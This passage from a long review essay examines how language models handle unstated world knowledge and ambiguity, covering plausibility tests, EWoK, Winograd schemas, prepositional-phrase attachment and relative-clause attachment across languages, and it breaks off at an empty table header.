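Saba's stronger argument, which does not depend on compression, is that the omitted facts are not in the data at all. "You cannot model what is not there", he wrote in *A Simple Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018). His example was a boy who wants to be a guitarist "because he thinks it is a great sounding instrument". "It" refers to the guitar, which the sentence never mentions, so a method that chooses among the nouns in the sentence cannot pick it. This is a fair objection to that method, but a language model can assign a probability to any word, including "guitar" as the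 answer to a question about what the boy thinks sounds great.

The general claim depends on whether unstated facts leave traces in text, and Gordon and Van Durme listed several ways in which they do:

- **Presuppositions.** "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that the speaker has two legs.
- **Disappointed expectations.** "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.
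- **Denials.** "The tree had no branches" would not be worth saying unless trees usually had them.

People seldom write that watches have dials, but they may write that the dial of a watch was cracked. Text even reflects the rule that nothing can be in two places at once, since alibis in detective stories depend on it. Gordon and Van Durme wanted extraction programs to look for such constructions. A language model has to predict the words in all of them anyway, but this does not guarantee that it will learn the general facts.

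In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but if "small" is replaced with "big", "it" refers to the trophy. Saba also argued that statistics cannot separate these two sentences, because "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability. He estimated that a purely data-driven system would need about 40 million examples to learn every variation, because it needs separate examples for bags, suitcases and briefcases. But a network that represents similar words by similar numbers can apply what it learns about suitcases to briefcases. The two adjectives are also not equally probable in every context, since "The trophy did not fit because the trophy was too" is much more likely to continue with "big".

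A few tests of actual models support Saba. In Lynch (2023, *EAI Researcher*), he points out that when a waiter says "The corner table wants another beer", everyone understands that the people at the table want it. In 2023, Saba gave a language model a similar sentence about a "loud omelet" that wanted another beer. The model answered that the sentence seemed to contain an error, though this was only one answer to one prompt.

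*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, tested a different kind of unstated meaning. It compared 313 people with 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 54 prompts in each of four languages. In one prompt, Mary has said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. Logically he might have, but people tend to take Mary to mean that he gets paid only if he mows. Some models followed the logical definition exactly and missed this inference, while others applied a single interpretation to every kind of "if" sentence. People infer the missing "only" from a convention of conversation, not from facts about lawns or money, so the result doesn't show that the models lack knowledge of events.

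### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf and colleagues tested how much five language models had learned about events from predicting text. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, all open models released between 2018 and 2023 and not further trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model pairs of short sentences, one plausible and one not, and counted how often the plausible one scored higher. For GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT, the score was the log-probability of the whole sentence. BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

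In three of the four sets of pairs below, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so a model can't succeed there just by preferring common words. In the other set, about the actor, one word differs. People rated the plausibility of the same sentences, and the researchers compared the average ratings. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Pairs | People | Models |
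|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 100% | 93–98% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 395 | 99% | 86–93% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 100% | 79–89% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 95% | 74–84% |

The models almost always ranked possible events above impossible ones. They did worse when the implausible event was merely unlikely, even where people found the choice easy. People scored 100% in the first row partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate those plausible sentences at least one point higher on average than the implausible ones. The researchers did not filter participants by their ratings of the sentences in the last row, where the gap is much larger.

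Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models learn selectional restrictions more easily than degrees of likelihood. A laptop can't be the subject of "buy" because the verb requires a buyer that can act. No such restriction rules out a boy tutoring his nanny, which is only unlikely. The easy attachment examples can likewise be resolved by selectional restrictions, while the watch sentences require the more specific knowledge of what is likely, on which the models did worse.

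Reporting bias is one possible explanation for the gap. Impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so a model correctly gives them low probabilities, but unlikely events are overrepresented because people find them interesting. In an additional test of seven models, performance on pairs like the nanny and the boy rose steadily with model size, while even the smallest models did well on pairs like the teacher and the laptop. The largest model, MPT, had 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its 84% is better read as part of this upward trend than as a limit on what models can learn from text.

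Most models scored "The dentist assisted the orderly" higher than the reverse, an understandable error because the human raters also preferred it by a small margin. A clearer failure was that only one of the five models scored "The craftsman taught the trainee" higher than "The trainee taught the craftsman".

The scores also reflected much besides plausibility. "The instructor purchased the computer" describes an event about as plausible as "The teacher bought the laptop", and people's ratings for such pairs of synonymous sentences were closely correlated (0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). The models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, because the probability of a sentence depends on how common its words are. A low probability therefore does not by itself mean that a model treats an event as implausible. Comparing sentences with the same words is safer, but it still measures what people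 are likely to write, including their tendency to write about unusual events.

Kauf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect plausibility from each network's internal activations. It succeeded, especially in the middle and later layers, but a classifier trained on impossible events did worse on unlikely ones. The networks therefore seem to represent impossible and unlikely events in partly different ways.

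### Knowledge that depends on context

A model can rank many sentences correctly because it has seen one of them, or something close to it, in training. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test to prevent this. Each of its 4,374 items has two contexts and two target sentences:

- **Context 1:** The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- **Context 2:** The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
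- **Target 1:** The piano is right of Ali.
- **Target 2:** The piano is left of Ali.

For full marks, a model must satisfy both of these conditions:

P(target 1 | context 1) > P(target 1 | context 2)

P(target 2 | context 2) > P(target 2 | context 1)

Each condition is worth half a point. A model can't score higher just because one target is a more common sentence than the other, since each target is compared only with itself in a different context. A model that ignored the contexts would score 0.5.

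Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80, while people scored 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone who is being rude is insulting or respecting another person, where they averaged 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 0.62, the best model scored 0.75, and people scored 0.96.

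This pattern fits reporting bias, since people rarely write about where a piano is after someone turns. But the piano item also requires the model to work out the effect of the turn. A model could know the relevant facts about left and right and still fail to combine them, so the low spatial scores could reflect missing knowledge, weak reasoning, or both. Spatial relations matter for resolving ambiguous attachments in sentences like "Put the book on the table in the briefcase", though that example requires knowing only the relative sizes of tables and briefcases.

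The results depended on the wording of the items and on how Ivanova and colleagues questioned the models. Replacing the names and objects in the items, which should make no difference, changed the overall scores of two models by up to 0.07. In nearly all cases, models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned than when they asked the models to rate plausibility or pick the matching context. Some models gave everything the same rating. A model may therefore contain information that it fails to use when asked for it directly.

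People made mistakes too. Many accepted that a bakery north of someone is south of them after they turn around. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier and had no chance to reason step by step before answering, which Ivanova and colleagues thought might improve the results. The 0.80 applies to that generation of open models and should not be used to estimate what models can do in 2026.

### How models solved the Winograd schemas

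The trophy and suitcase sentences belong to a set of tests modeled on Winograd's story of the councilmen. In a Winograd schema, changing one word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to, and the grammar doesn't indicate the answer. The computer scientist Hector Levesque and his colleagues proposed the schemas in 2012 as a test of machine intelligence. Levesque's reason, quoted in *On the Winograd Schema* (2018), was that solving one takes knowledge "not expressed in the words of the sentence", and that using such knowledge is what people informally call thinking. People choose the intended answer about 92% of the time.

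Language models offer a simple way to attempt these problems. A researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities of the words that follow:

- P("was too small" | The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the trophy)
- P("was too small" | The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

If the second is higher, the model's answer is the suitcase. By around 2020, larger models with further training on similar problems were doing about as well as people. Nobody had entered facts about trophies or suitcases by hand. This counts against Bar-Hillel's view that a machine would need someone to supply a universal encyclopedia, and against Saba's estimate of 40 million examples.

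High scores on Winograd schemas did not establish that the models had the knowledge the schemas were meant to require. Kauf and colleagues cite studies from 2021 in which models with high scores on tests of world knowledge fell to chance once researchers properly controlled for simple word co-occurrence patterns. If "suitcase" occurs with "too small" more often than "trophy" does, a model can choose correctly without representing which object was meant to go inside the other. Ivanova and colleagues also note that later versions of the test relaxed the requirement that items come in matched pairs. The pairs matter because a model that always picks "suitcase" gets one of the two sentences right and the other wrong.

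### A language model as a control

The success of the models raised a question about people. If word statistics are enough to choose the right referent, readers who seem to use world knowledge might be using word statistics too. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested this with 30 new items about physical events, such as:

- When the rock fell on the vase, it broke.
- When the vase fell on the rock, it broke.

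Swapping the nouns leaves the grammar and vocabulary unchanged, but in both sentences the vase is more likely to break. Other items depended on properties such as mass, hardness, melting point and flammability. The items were new, so the model could not have memorized them.

The researchers first measured two influences separately. To measure linguistic bias, they replaced the nouns with two equally suitable ones, such as a green vase and a purple vase, so any preference had to come from a noun's position or role in the sentence. To measure world-knowledge bias, they described the situation and asked directly which object would be more likely to break. Different groups of students, 33 in all, answered the two kinds of question.

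Another 41 students then read the original sentences and answered questions such as "What broke?" They chose the physically more plausible object 85% of the time. The researchers tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, from 2022) by replacing the pronoun with each noun and comparing the log-probabilities of the remaining words. This method selected the more plausible object for 73% of the sentences.

The main analysis used GPT-3 as a control, much as experimenters control for word length or frequency. It asks whether the world-knowledge ratings still help to predict people's choices when GPT-3's probabilities and the linguistic bias are already in the equation. If GPT-3 captured everything that guided people's choices, the ratings would add nothing. The improvement is measured by a statistic called chi-squared:

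χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood with the ratings − log-likelihood without them)

When one predictor is added, an improvement in fit above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Adding the ratings improved the fit by 65.2 when the equation contained only linguistic bias, and by 50.6 when it also contained GPT-3. Adding GPT-3 to an equation that already contained the ratings improved the fit by 2.80, which was not significant. Linguistic bias and GPT-3 together accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's choices, compared with about 55% for linguistic bias and the ratings.

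GPT-3 had clearly learned something relevant, since its preferences correlated with the world-knowledge ratings (0.55). It gave the less plausible answer for 16 of the 60 sentences. Eight of these errors came from four items that it got wrong in both orders, such as whether a lime or a can of tomatoes would get squashed in a shopping bag, and whether keys or coins would make a hole in a pocket. The other eight came from items where it chose the second noun in both orders. Word order seems to have sometimes outweighed what GPT-3 had learned about the objects.

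The students might have thought about physics only because someone asked them what broke. In a second experiment, 141 students read longer passages a few words at a time, with no question about the pronoun. Some passages then mentioned that the vase "was still intact", which contradicts the plausible reading of "it broke". Students read the words just after this contradiction 55 milliseconds more slowly than when the passage mentioned that the rock was still intact. There was no such difference when the earlier sentence named the object that broke instead of using "it". The students must therefore have already taken "it" to mean the vase. Controlling for GPT-3's surprisal barely changed the result (χ² fell from 9.94 to 9.87).

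The researchers concluded that people use knowledge that is not available in language alone. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because controlling for GPT-3's probabilities accounts only for what GPT-3 captures, which is an imperfect measure of what text contains. If a better model put the lime and the tomatoes the right way round, its probabilities would explain some of the variation that the ratings explain here. The researchers accepted that a much larger model might account for all of it, but added that this would not show that people work the same way, because GPT-3 had already been trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard.

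The ratings show what people judge to be likely, but not where they learned it. A student may know that vases break more easily than rocks from handling them, from reading about them, or both. The ratings also had an advantage over the model's probabilities, because the students who gave the ratings answered almost the same question as those in the main experiment, while the model was not asked about breaking.

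The researchers avoided later GPT models because those had been further trained on human ratings of their answers, so their probabilities didn't reflect text alone. Text-davinci-002 had some additional training on users' requests, so its probabilities didn't reflect text alone either. A cleaner test would repeat the analysis with a stronger model trained only to predict text and measure how far the 50.6 falls.

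## Language models on prepositional phrases

A language model may have learned that watches have dials and still attach "with the small dial" to the wrong word. To test for this error, researchers need a way to measure which attachment a model prefers and a standard for judging that preference.

### Measures and standards

One measure is log-probability scoring. The researcher writes out each reading as an unambiguous text and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two texts. For "She repaired the watch with the small dial", the texts might be "The watch had the small dial" and "She used the small dial for the repair":

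Preference = log P(text for noun attachment) − log P(text for verb attachment)

A positive result favors noun attachment. The method doesn't use questions or instructions, so it works even on models trained only to predict text. But the two texts contain different words, and one may score higher just because its wording is more common.

The other measure is forced choice, in which the researcher asks a question such as "Which had the small dial, the watch or the repair kit?" and records the answer. People can answer the same question, so it is easy to compare them with models. But the answer may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. The two measures can also give different impressions of how strong a preference is. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and always outputs its most probable answer, it will choose that answer every time.

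Researchers have used three standards of success:

1. The model picks the intended reading, as recorded by the researchers or by earlier annotators.
2. When something shifts people's choices, it shifts the model's choices in the same direction.
3. The model chooses each reading as often as people do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people choose noun attachment for "I saw the man with the telescope" 20% of the time after a story with one man and 50% after a story with two. A model that chose it 2% of the time after the first story and 6% after the second would shift in the right direction, but its percentages would be far too low. If a model instead chose it 35% of the time after both stories, it would match people's average but ignore the context. The first standard doesn't apply here, because the sentence has no single correct reading.

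### The toddler, the eggs and the bowl

Blackmore and Stone used the first standard and log-probability scoring on their photo captions, in which a phrase can attach to either of two nouns. They set aside 532 of the 730 captions because the attachment made no difference. In 322 of these, the relation carries over from one noun to the other, as in "A man in green pants on a bicycle", where the pants are on the bicycle too. Another 138 begin with a group, as in "A crowd of people around a bike rail". Of the remaining 198, the phrase attaches to the first noun in 82 and to the second in 116, so always choosing the second would be right 58.6% of the time.

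For the caption "A toddler with eggs in a bowl", the method works as follows:

1. Give the model the opening sentence "There is a toddler with eggs."
2. Continue with "The toddler is in a bowl" and, separately, with "The eggs are in a bowl".
3. In each case, multiply together the probabilities of the tokens in "in a bowl".
4. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio:

P = ln [ P("in a bowl" | the toddler is) / P("in a bowl" | the eggs are) ]

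If the two probabilities were 0.0002 and 0.004 (invented figures), the score would be ln(0.05), or about −3.0, which favors the eggs. Both probabilities are for the same three words, so the score doesn't depend on how common the word "bowl" is. This advantage is harder to get when one candidate is a verb. "She used the small dial" and "The watch had the small dial" express different relations, and the model may assign a higher probability to "used" or "had" for reasons unrelated to dials.

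In principle, a score above zero favors the first noun, but Blackmore and Stone set the threshold by training a simple classifier on the labeled captions. The resulting threshold was slightly above zero, since "Kids at a water park on steps" scored 0.19 and the classifier still attached "on steps" to the park. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the captions, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every caption had been tested once.

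Blackmore and Stone tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and VERA, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023 to judge whether statements are plausible. VERA was trained on about 7 million correct and incorrect statements and scores each new statement between 0 and 1. They chose it because it was meant to reduce the effect of reporting bias. They scored the two descriptions of each caption with VERA and again took the logarithm of the ratio.

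| Information used | Llama 3.1 8B | VERA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plausibility | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Information structure | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Both | 93.5% | 92.4% |

For Llama, the paper's introduction gives 89.4% for plausibility and 92.9% for both. Each figure differs from the one in the table by about one caption.

These scores show that probabilities learned from text contain much of what is needed to attach phrases in captions, but simple patterns, such as attaching every "of" phrase to the nearer noun, cover 98 of the 198 captions. On the other 100, Llama's plausibility score was right 85% of the time and VERA's 87%. Those figures better reflect how the models do when attachment depends on knowledge of the particular things in the picture. Blackmore and Stone labeled the captions themselves, did not compare the models with other readers, and warn against treating their results as an unbiased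 estimate of performance.

### When the likelier event is the wrong reading

The second row of the table concerns information structure, the way a sentence divides what it is about from what it adds. Blackmore and Stone included it because of captions like "dog with head in snow". This caption has a plausibility score of 3.13, which means Llama assigned "in snow" about 23 times as high a probability after "The dog is" as after "The head is" (e^3.13 ≈ 23). This is a reasonable estimate of how likely the events are, but readers reject the reading in which "in snow" describes the dog, because "with head" would then add nothing.

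To capture this, Blackmore and Stone measured how complete the caption would be without its last phrase. They compared the probability of a period at two points:

IS = ln [ P(period | dog with head) / P(period | dog with head in snow) ]

The score is −3.32, which means that Llama assigned a period about 28 times as much probability after the full caption as after "dog with head". A score this low suggests that "dog with head" was unfinished and that "in snow" completes the description of the head. The combined classifier, which weighs this score against plausibility, attached the phrase correctly.

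Adding information structure corrected 12 of the captions that Llama had got wrong on plausibility alone. The net gain was only about nine, so the addition must also have introduced a few errors. Some of the corrected captions resemble the dog example. Others end in "in the foreground", such as "A winter landscape with two people in the foreground", where the phrase describes the people.

Adding information structure to the plausibility score helped Llama but not VERA. On plausibility alone, VERA was right about all nine captions that ended in "in the foreground" or "in the background", while Llama was right about five, rising to seven with both scores. Part of Llama's gain may therefore have come from correcting poor plausibility estimates, so it is less certain that Llama needs a separate measure of what a writer would bother to mention. However, VERA got the dog caption wrong even with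 both scores, and a better estimate of how likely events are cannot be expected to fix a caption whose intended reading is the less likely one.

### Asking what the phrase modifies

Earlier researchers often asked language models about grammar, which Blackmore and Stone never did with Llama, and got worse results. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Syntax?* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 models on nine grammatical topics, using questions generated from the hand-annotated syntax trees of the Penn Treebank. It had 310 true/false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions on prepositional phrases. Its examples are "I like the book on my shelf", where the phrase describes the book, and "I hide the book on my shelf", where it gives the hiding place.

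Prepositional phrases were the hardest topic on average. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 36.4 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for the easiest topic. Random answers would score about 29 over the whole test. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Score on prepositional phrases |
|---|---:|
| Baichuan2 13B | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 49.7 |
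| GPT-3.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4 | 81.5 |

GPT-4 did worse on adverbial modifiers (73.6) than on prepositional phrases, so attachment was not the hardest topic for every model.

Zhou and colleagues also followed one model, Baichuan2 7B, through its training on 2.64 trillion tokens. It improved on most topics but stayed close to chance on prepositional phrases, which suggests that more text alone did not help a model of that size with this topic. In several families, including Llama 2 and Baichuan2, the version trained for conversation did better on prepositional phrases than the one trained only to predict text. Conversational training may have improved how the models attach phrases, or it may have only taught them to answer questions about attachments they could already make. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The models also had to answer without reasoning step by step.

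In 2023, Saba asked a model even more directly what a phrase "modifies". In "Put the book on the table in the briefcase", the model attached the last phrase to "table", where Saba wanted the verb. In "The gangsters decided to sell the shotguns in the U-Haul truck", it attached the last phrase to "sell", where Saba wanted a noun. A fixed preference for verbs or for nouns would not produce both errors.

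Saba attributed both replies to missing background knowledge. The model may instead have had the knowledge but not applied it when asked about grammar. Ivanova and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared models' probabilities with the models' answers. Asking the same model whether a table fits in a briefcase would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Saba calls the model only "LLM", and the examples are now mainly of historical interest.

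*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) later reported a much better result. Without any worked examples, GPT-4 chose the correct attachment in 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences, while the Stanford parser managed 10. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's accuracy runs from 76% to 99%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.00002 for the difference between the two systems, but this is the probability of getting at least 19 of 20 right by flipping a coin. It therefore compares GPT-4 with guessing, not with the parser, although a gap of 19 to 10 is also unlikely to be due to chance.

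Although the paper is from 2026, it tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the result does not describe current models. It also doesn't show how much of GPT-4's success depended on plausibility, because the paper didn't vary the plausibility of a phrase while keeping everything else the same. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, did this with Turkish relative clauses and found that plausibility guided models' choices much less reliably than people's.

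### The hunter and the poachers

People also choose noun attachment more often when a story contains two things that the noun could refer to. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested whether models do the same, using 32 sets of short passages. In their example set, the story introduces a hunter and either one or two poachers, then continues with "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle". The models then answered one of two yes-or-no questions, either whether the hunter used a rifle or whether the poacher had one. Below, "the hunter" and "the poacher" also refer to their counterparts in the other sets.

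Cai and colleagues ran each item 1,000 times on ChatGPT (the version of January 9, 2023) and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They counted "yes" to the question about the hunter as verb attachment and "no" as noun attachment, and did the reverse for the question about the poacher. Overall, ChatGPT chose verb attachment 94% of the time and Vicuna 63%. The table shows how often each chose noun attachment:

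| Condition | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|
| One poacher in the story | 6% | 36% |
| Two poachers in the story | 6% | 37% |
| Question about the hunter | 3% | 3% |
| Question about the poacher | 9% | 72% |

The number of poachers made no difference to ChatGPT and hardly any to Vicuna. By the second standard, then, both models failed.

The last two rows show that the questions do not force a choice between attachments. Vicuna answered yes 97% of the time to the question about the hunter and 72% of the time to the question about the poacher. Both answers can be true, since a hunter with a rifle can kill a poacher who also has one. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models may have kept both interpretations or may have tended to say yes. Either way, Vicuna's 63% averages two very different sets of answers and does not show a moderate preference for verb attachment.

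The passages might also have had little effect on people. In the version for ChatGPT, an adjective such as "dangerous" may already single out one of the two poachers, so readers have less need of "with a rifle" to tell which one is meant. Cai and colleagues removed the adjective for Vicuna, and the context still had almost no effect. Another difference from the human experiments may have affected both models. In Altmann and Steedman's story about two safes, readers had already learned what set one safe apart before they reached the test sentence. In the example about the hunter, they are not told that either poacher has a rifle. A rifle is also such an obvious means of killing that context can do little to make readers attach the phrase to the noun.

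Cai and colleagues had no human percentages to compare with the models'. They relied on Altmann and Steedman, who had measured reading times rather than answers and used different stories. The experiment therefore shows that the number of poachers did not affect the answers of two models from early 2023, but it does not show how much those answers differed from the answers people would give after reading the same passages.

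Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, collected the missing human answers as part of a larger comparison of 20 models with 1,905 people. They changed the questions to the form "Who had a rifle, the hunter or the poacher?", so that a yes-bias could no longer affect the result. They then used the third standard and scored how closely the proportions matched:

Score = 1 − ½ × [KL(people, average) + KL(model, average)]

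The "average" is the midpoint between the people's proportions and the model's. KL measures how far one set of proportions is from another. It is the sum of each proportion times the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding proportion in the other set. Suppose that 60% of people answer "the hunter", 40% answer "the poacher", and a model always answers "the hunter". The average is then 80% for the hunter and 20% for the poacher. With logarithms to base 2, the KL values are about 0.15 for the people and 0.32 for the model, and the score is 0.76, or 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can therefore score in the seventies without ever giving the answer that two fifths of people prefer.

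Going by the experiment numbers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 77 on this task, and the lowest-scoring model, Zephyr 7B beta, scored 7. The paper's list of experiments and its results table give different numbers for the syntax experiments, so these scores may belong to a different task.

Duan and colleagues do not report how often people or models chose the poacher, or whether two poachers made that answer more common. They seem to have calculated each item's score from the answers to both versions of the story combined. If so, a model could get a high score even if it ignored the context, like the one that chose noun attachment for the telescope sentence 35% of the time after either story. The original experiment was designed to compare one poacher with two, and that comparison would have to be reported separately.

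### Inside Gemma-2

ChatGPT's 94% suggests a strong expectation that "with" will introduce an instrument. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, looked for the source of such an expectation inside the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, an open model from Google. They wrote 100 prompts that each mention one possible instrument and one possible attribute, and end just before one of them would be named. In one prompt, a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, and the final words are "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The model can continue with "saw", the instrument used for the cutting, or "notch", an attribute of the beam.

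Gemma-2's output was the instrument in 75% of cases, the attribute in 4%, and some other word in 21%. Arnold and Gröbner then investigated which parts of the network caused this preference. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Gemma-2 has 208 heads, 8 in each of its 26 layers.

Each head adds a list of numbers to a running total, from which the network finally calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can work out how much one head directly adds to the score of each word:

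Contribution = (head's output · notch) − (head's output · saw)

In this formula, "notch" and "saw" stand for the lists of numbers the network uses to score those words. The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. A positive contribution favors the attribute, and a negative one favors the instrument. One head in the first layer, labeled L0H2, consistently favored the instrument more strongly than any other head. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately, had effects at most about a tenth as large.

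Finally, they multiplied part of this head's calculation by negative numbers from −1 to −5. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, and one below −1 also strengthens the reversed effect, although they describe this as turning the head down.

| Continuation | Unchanged | Head scaled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instrument | 75% | 33% |
| Attribute | 4% | 36% |
| Another word | 21% | 31% |

Scaling other heads had a much weaker effect, so L0H2 influences which word comes next. But in the last row, nearly a third of the continuations were now neither of the two intended words.

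Arnold and Gröbner say openly that they turned phrase attachment into phrase completion, and the two tasks differ in an important way. A reader who attaches a phrase already has its final noun and must decide what the phrase modifies. Gemma-2 had to supply the noun. Before the noun arrives, a strong expectation of an instrument is reasonable, but the noun can overturn it:

Odds of noun attachment = [P(noun attachment) / P(verb attachment)] × [P("notch" | noun attachment) / P("notch" | verb attachment)]

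Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", a model gives verb attachment a probability of 0.95, and that "notch" has a probability of 0.05 if the phrase describes the beam and 0.0001 if it names a tool. After "notch" appears, the odds are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.05 / 0.0001), or about 26 to 1, in favor of noun attachment. Such a model would attach "with a notch" correctly even though it would nearly always complete the sentence with "saw".

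The completions are also an imperfect measure of how the model attached the phrase. Arnold and Gröbner intended each noun to have only one possible role, but some could have either. In one prompt, the supposed attribute is "vaccine", but most readers would take "The nurse treats the arm with a vaccine" to mean that the vaccine is the treatment, which is verb attachment. The prompts also introduce the instrument before the attribute, so a tendency to repeat the first of the two would look the same as a preference for instruments. Swapping the two opening sentences would test this.

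A researcher could test whether L0H2 affects attachment by giving Gemma-2 the complete sentence "The carpenter cuts the beam with a notch" and comparing the probabilities of "The beam has a notch" and "The carpenter used a notch", with and without scaling the head. If the preference stayed the same, the head would influence which noun the model writes but not how it interprets a phrase already in the sentence.

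## Relative clauses: people and models compared

In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", the relative clause can modify either of two nouns. This makes relative clauses easier to test than phrases like "with the small dial", which can modify either a noun or a verb. A researcher can spell out the two readings as "The son had a beard" and "The man had a beard", which differ in only one word. Changing one noun can also make either reading more plausible. "The son of the woman who had a beard" favors the son (high attachment), and "the daughter of the man who had a beard" favors the man (low attachment).

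The default attachment also differs between languages. When both readings are equally plausible, English speakers usually choose low attachment, as Late Closure predicts, while Spanish speakers have chosen high attachment in many experiments. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model has learned a particular language's default, and whether plausibility can override that default.

### Do models learn each language's default?

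*Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the default attachment preferences that earlier experiments found. English, Arabic, Chinese and Norwegian favor low attachment, while French, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Korean favor high attachment. German and Portuguese appear in both lists because experiments have produced conflicting results.

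Defaults also vary within a language. People choose high attachment more often when the relative clause is long ("who too frequently drank" rather than "who drank"), possibly because readers prefer to balance long phrases with long ones. *Investigating Syntactic Biases in Multilingual Transformers with RC Attachment Ambiguities* (Kamerath and De Santo, 2025) describes an experiment in which Italians favored high attachment after verbs of perception but low attachment after other verbs, as English speakers do. The Italian for "Maria heard the grandma of the girls who was screaming" can also mean that Maria heard the grandma screaming, and this additional structure looks like high attachment.

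Early neural networks did not reproduce the difference between English and Spanish. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on Wikipedia in each language. They compared the surprisal of "was" after two beginnings:

- Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephew of the teachers that **was**
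- Andrew had dinner yesterday with the nephews of the teacher that **was**

"Was" must agree with a singular noun, so the relative clause has to attach high after the first beginning and low after the second. On a large set of such sentences, the networks' surprisal was lower with low attachment in both languages, by 0.77 in English and 0.21 in Spanish. The networks showed no preference on the 24 original Spanish items.

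The English result resembles human behavior, but it probably reflects a preference for the nearest noun. In "Everybody ignored the boys that the girl hated that", the next verb should agree with "boys", because "girl" is inside the first relative clause. The networks still favored agreement with "girl".

Davis and van Schijndel also trained networks on an artificial language and found that they learned to prefer high attachment if at least half of the relative clauses attached high. In real Spanish text, fewer than half do. Among relative clauses with only one possible attachment, low attachment was 69% more common than high attachment in Spanish Wikipedia and 21% more common in a collection of news. Spanish readers thus seem to favor a reading that Spanish writers intend less often. Davis and van Schijndel suggested that readers use information that does not guide writers, in which case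 a model might not learn how people read from any amount of text.

Later models did better, at least when researchers asked them questions. Lee and colleagues gave five models 32 sets of sentences from an earlier experiment on people, with four versions of each, and asked whom the relative clause modified. The table shows how often the models chose high attachment:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | German |
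|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1% | 48% | 54% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 88% | 81% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 22% | 27% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Every model chose high attachment least often in English, so none simply applied the English default to every language. But the models did not match people closely. In the earlier experiment, people favored high attachment in French and German but, unusually, low attachment in Spanish. Gemini and GPT-3.5 strongly favored high attachment in Spanish. Lee and colleagues also tested Japanese and Korean, but had to discard more than half of those answers, mostly because the models had not identified the relative clause correctly.

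These results do not refute the suggestion about raw text, because chat models are trained to do more than predict text. Kamerath and De Santo returned to word probabilities and tested five smaller models on 24 sets of Italian sentences. They found no significant preference for either attachment and no effect of the main verb. In English, one of the models, XLM-RoBERTa, strongly favored high attachment, whereas people favor low attachment.

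The English result may have a simpler explanation. In the published examples, such as "the son of the doctors that was/were having dinner", the verb is always "was" for high attachment and "were" for low attachment, so a model that assigns "was" a higher probability in general would appear to favor high attachment. Davis and van Schijndel avoided this problem by keeping the verb the same and changing the nouns.

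### Plausibility with and against the default

The sentence about the woman and the beard comes from MultiWho, a collection of 96 sets of sentences in each of six languages. Each set has an ambiguous version, one with a cue for high attachment and one with a cue for low attachment. The cues are about age, sex or occupation, as in "the brother of the baby who was driving a car".

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, tested 65 native English speakers and three models by forced choice, with questions such as "Who had a beard?" These are the results for English:

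| | High attachment without a cue | Followed a cue for high attachment | Followed a cue for low attachment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
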